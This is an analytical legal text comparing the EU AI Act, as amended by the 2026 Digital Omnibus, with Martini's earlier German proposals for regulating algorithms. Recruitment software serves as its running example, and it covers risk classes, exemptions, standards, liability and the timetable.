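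vzbv then assessed the progress of the German government and the European Commission together, first in vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2020), six months after the report, and again in vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2021), two years after it. By the time of the second evaluation, in October 2021, the European Commission had proposed the AI Act.

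## The EU AI Act compared with Martini's model, 2020 to 2026

Most of Martini's proposals needed EU legislation, because the GDPR lets member states make their own rules on personal data only where one of its clauses allows it. Article 23, the clause on information duties, lets them reduce those duties but not add to them. Germany also could not introduce a general approval procedure for data-processing software on its own. Even the "comply or explain" code needed EU legislation, because it is not one of the forms of self-regulation set out in the GDPR.

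He gives no figures for his other argument, that companies would move to member states with weaker rules. Common rules would solve only part of that problem, since a company could still move to a country whose authorities rarely enforce them.

Martini mostly wanted to extend the GDPR. He drafted a sentence for its Article 35 requiring operators of sensitive software to publish the main results of their impact assessments on their websites. But he doubted that Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU legislate on data protection, covered a broader assessment of a technology's effects. He pointed to Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise the internal market, as the basis for that assessment. The AI Act rests on both articles, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

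The EU wrote the AI Act as a separate law, modelled on product safety rules, instead of extending the GDPR. This changed who has the duties. The GDPR mainly binds the organisation that uses the data, such as an employer screening job applicants. The AI Act places most duties on the provider, which develops the screening software or sells it under its own name, and fewer on the employer, which the Act calls the deployer.

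### From the White Paper to the regulation

The European Commission presented its plans in a White Paper in February 2020. An application would count as high-risk if both its sector and its particular use involved significant risks, and only high-risk applications would have to meet special requirements. The Commission made an exception for recruitment, which it wanted to treat as high-risk in every sector. In June 2020, the German government objected that the two-part test could miss dangerous uses outside the chosen sectors, and asked for a better classification.

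The Commission's proposal of April 2021 dropped that test. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks, and the Parliament and the member states later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The resulting Regulation 2024/1689 entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### The classes

The Act's original eight prohibitions include social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, inferring people's emotions at work. The Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the ban on inferring emotions to recruitment too, so an employer may not use software that infers an applicant's emotions from a video interview. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans from 2 December 2026, one on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems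 that generate child sexual abuse material.

A system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment entry includes software that places targeted job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates.

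Annex III also separates uses of facial recognition that share one column in Martini's table. Springlex's text of *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* includes systems that identify people remotely but excludes those that only confirm someone is who they claim to be.

Transparency duties apply to certain systems whatever their risk class. A chatbot that answers applicants' questions must make clear that it is a machine, and providers of image or text generators must mark the output as artificial. The Act imposes hardly any duties on most other systems, including film recommendations. Martini would have applied nine of his fifteen instruments to film recommendations, and possibly logging as well. His model also covered simple software, whereas the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their results. A filter that rejects every applicant below a grade set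 by the employer would probably fall outside the Act, even though it can exclude people from a job just as effectively as a neural network.

### How a use gets onto the list

The Act defines risk almost exactly as Martini does, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This is weak evidence of his influence, because the EU's Machinery Directive contained a very similar definition in 2006. Providers do not have to calculate the risk of each recruitment tool to find its class, because lawmakers judged the typical uses in advance and listed the high-risk ones in Annex III, a positive list of the kind Martini recommended.

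Under Article 7, the Commission may add a use to the list if it is at least as dangerous as those already on it. Several criteria resemble Martini's, including the sensitivity of the data, the number of people affected, whether the harm is reversible, and whether people depend on the result because they cannot reasonably opt out. Recruitment fits the last criterion well, since an applicant who objects to an employer's software often has no other way to apply. The Commission must also consider the benefits of the use and any evidence that it has already caused harm.

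However, the Commission may add uses only within the eight existing areas. Martini wanted sellers that set individual prices to give reasons, manage risks and keep logs, but the Commission could not add individual pricing by ordinary online shops unless it fell under an area such as essential services. Otherwise, the EU would need new legislation. This limit is consistent with Martini's view that delegated acts may change only the non-essential parts of a law.

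### Applicant selection under both models

The table compares the main duties for software that evaluates job applicants.

| Duty | 2019 opinion | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Informing applicants | yes | yes, by the employer |
| Reasons for a decision | yes | explanation on request |
| Impact assessment | yes | not for most private employers |
| Official approval | no | no, the provider assesses its own system |
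| Risk management | yes | yes, by the provider |
| Logging | yes | yes, with logs kept for at least six months |
| Strict liability | no | no |

The AI Act's duty to inform applicants also covers software that only assists a human decision, which addresses the gap Martini had criticised in the GDPR. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. Martini's "package leaflet" would also have named the comparison groups.

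The largest difference is the impact assessment. The Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer may still need a GDPR assessment, but Martini objected to that assessment's narrow focus on data protection.

### Exemptions and self-assessment

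Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that a system whose use appears in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment. Software that removes duplicate applications could qualify. But such a system is always high-risk if it profiles people, so a tool that ranks applicants by their predicted performance cannot use the exemption. Without that rule, the exemption for preparatory tasks could have recreated the gap Martini saw in the GDPR's treatment of credit scores.

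Martini wanted an authority to confirm any downgrade of a system's risk class. Under the Act, the provider documents its reasoning and registers the system, and an authority may check the classification later. This spares the authorities thousands of routine decisions, but they have to notice the doubtful cases themselves. In 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing the registration. The European Union kept it but removed the short public summary of why the provider considers the system harmless, so outsiders can still see in the database which exemption a provider has used, but not its reasons.

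Providers also do the conformity assessment for recruitment software themselves. They check their quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessment body. Martini would not have required approval for recruitment software either. He did consider requiring it for software that authorities use to allocate social benefits, which providers assess themselves under the Act.

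Martini objected to approval partly because software changes afterwards. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but for systems that keep learning, it excludes changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment. This keeps the procedure workable, but makes it depend on the provider correctly predicting how its system will develop.

### Private standards and a numerical threshold

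The Act's requirements are general. For instance, a provider must examine its data for possible bias, but the Act does not specify a statistical test. European standards organisations, which are private bodies, are writing the details. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

Martini's objection to statutes that adopt future versions of a private standard is based on Germany's constitution, which does not bind the EU directly. The Act partly addresses the concern behind his objection, since the Commission must publish a reference to a standard before the standard has this legal effect, and providers may comply in other ways. Martini also doubted whether a mainly technical committee could define legal exceptions accurately. The same doubt applies to a committee deciding how much statistical disadvantage for women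 is acceptable in a recruitment tool.

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties, citing the standards bodies' delays in producing standards as one of the main reasons.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks, poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then assess and reduce those risks. This threshold has the weakness Martini saw in purely quantitative thresholds, since computing power does not show who uses a model or for what. But a provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on the basis of its capabilities and reach. Because the Act combines the threshold with judgement, it is closer to Martini's approach than it would be with the threshold alone.

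A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system. Since the Omnibus, the Act has explicitly required the original provider to supply documentation, information about known limitations and technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A small recruitment firm could then have all the duties of a provider without the information it needs to fulfil them.

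### Liability

The AI Act does not create a right to compensation. It leaves existing claims intact, according to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The EU partly addressed compensation in the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they are not at fault. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

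These rules resemble Martini's proposals for care robots and for easing the burden of proof. However, the directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, so it does not help an applicant rejected by biased software. In 2022, the Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

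Germany's General Equal Treatment Act already requires an employer to disprove discrimination once an applicant has proved facts that suggest it. Such facts are hard to find, but the explanation under the AI Act could help. Martini considered Germany free to add its own liability rules, so the failure of the EU proposal does not rule out national ones.

### The timetable after the Omnibus

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. Those duties now apply later in several areas, including employment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

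| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, and marking of output from generators already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III, including applicant selection |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

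The right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026, but only for high-risk systems. The rules that define which recruitment systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so applicants can hardly rely on this right yet.

Recruitment software that is on the market before that date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If even one unit is sold before then, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A private employer could therefore use an old system for years without the new safeguards, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest. Martini had wanted operators to keep testing learning systems throughout their use, because problems may appear long after launch.

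The European Union also now allows employers to process specially protected data, such as ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to detect bias and other data would not be enough. Employers do not have to look for bias, though. The EU also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. This could affect care robots that legally count as machinery.

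The German government's draft law of September 2025 made the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy, the main supervisor of AI systems. Existing regulators would keep sectors such as medical devices, and the agency would house a competence centre to support them. Martini had opposed a new authority for algorithms but suggested a support unit that could take on some market surveillance. The draft gave the central agency more power than he envisaged. The EU's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, while national authorities are generally responsible for the employers that use them.

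### Criticism of the risk classes

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly postponed its requirements. The second point is largely right for recruitment software, where the main requirements are unchanged, but less convincing for machinery, which now follows a different route. The EU acknowledges that compliance has been more burdensome than expected, but blames late standards and slow preparations by national authorities rather than the requirements. The delay will help only if the EU is right about the causes.

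In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Martin Ebers (2024) argues instead that the Act's risk classes are too rigid and rest on too little empirical evidence and no proper weighing of risks against benefits. A tool that selects five seasonal workers is in the same class as one that screens applicants for a national supermarket chain. Martini's risk formula would distinguish between them by the number of people affected. The Act does simplify some paperwork for smaller companies, but this depends on the company's size, not on the danger of its software.

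The usual defence of fixed classes is that companies can identify their duties without waiting for an individual assessment. This is a real advantage, and Martini wanted lists for much the same reason. The advantage is smaller where the exemption in Article 6(3) is unclear. The Commission should have issued guidelines on classification by February 2026, but they were still in draft when the Omnibus appeared, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

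### Did the German proposals influence the EU?

The clearest evidence that the EU knew the model is in the 2020 White Paper, which mentions the Data Ethics Commission's call for five levels of regulation, from none to a complete ban. But the White Paper cites this call, along with a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification scheme, as a sign that member states were taking separate approaches. It then proposes a simpler division into high-risk and other applications. The range of classes in the 2021 proposal was closer to the German model. By then the Commission had also held a public consultation, and it could draw on decades of EU product safety law, which already linked the type of assessment to the danger of a product.

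The White Paper does not name Martini. The Act names neither him nor the Data Ethics Commission, and refers instead to the ethics guidelines of the EU's own expert group. Any influence he had on the Act probably came through the German commission, but it is uncertain how much he contributed even to the commission's five risk levels.

In 2024, Martini and Christiane Wendehorst, who had co-chaired the Data Ethics Commission, published an edited legal commentary on the AI Act. Courts and authorities may use such commentaries to interpret unclear provisions, so Martini could still influence how the Act works in practice.
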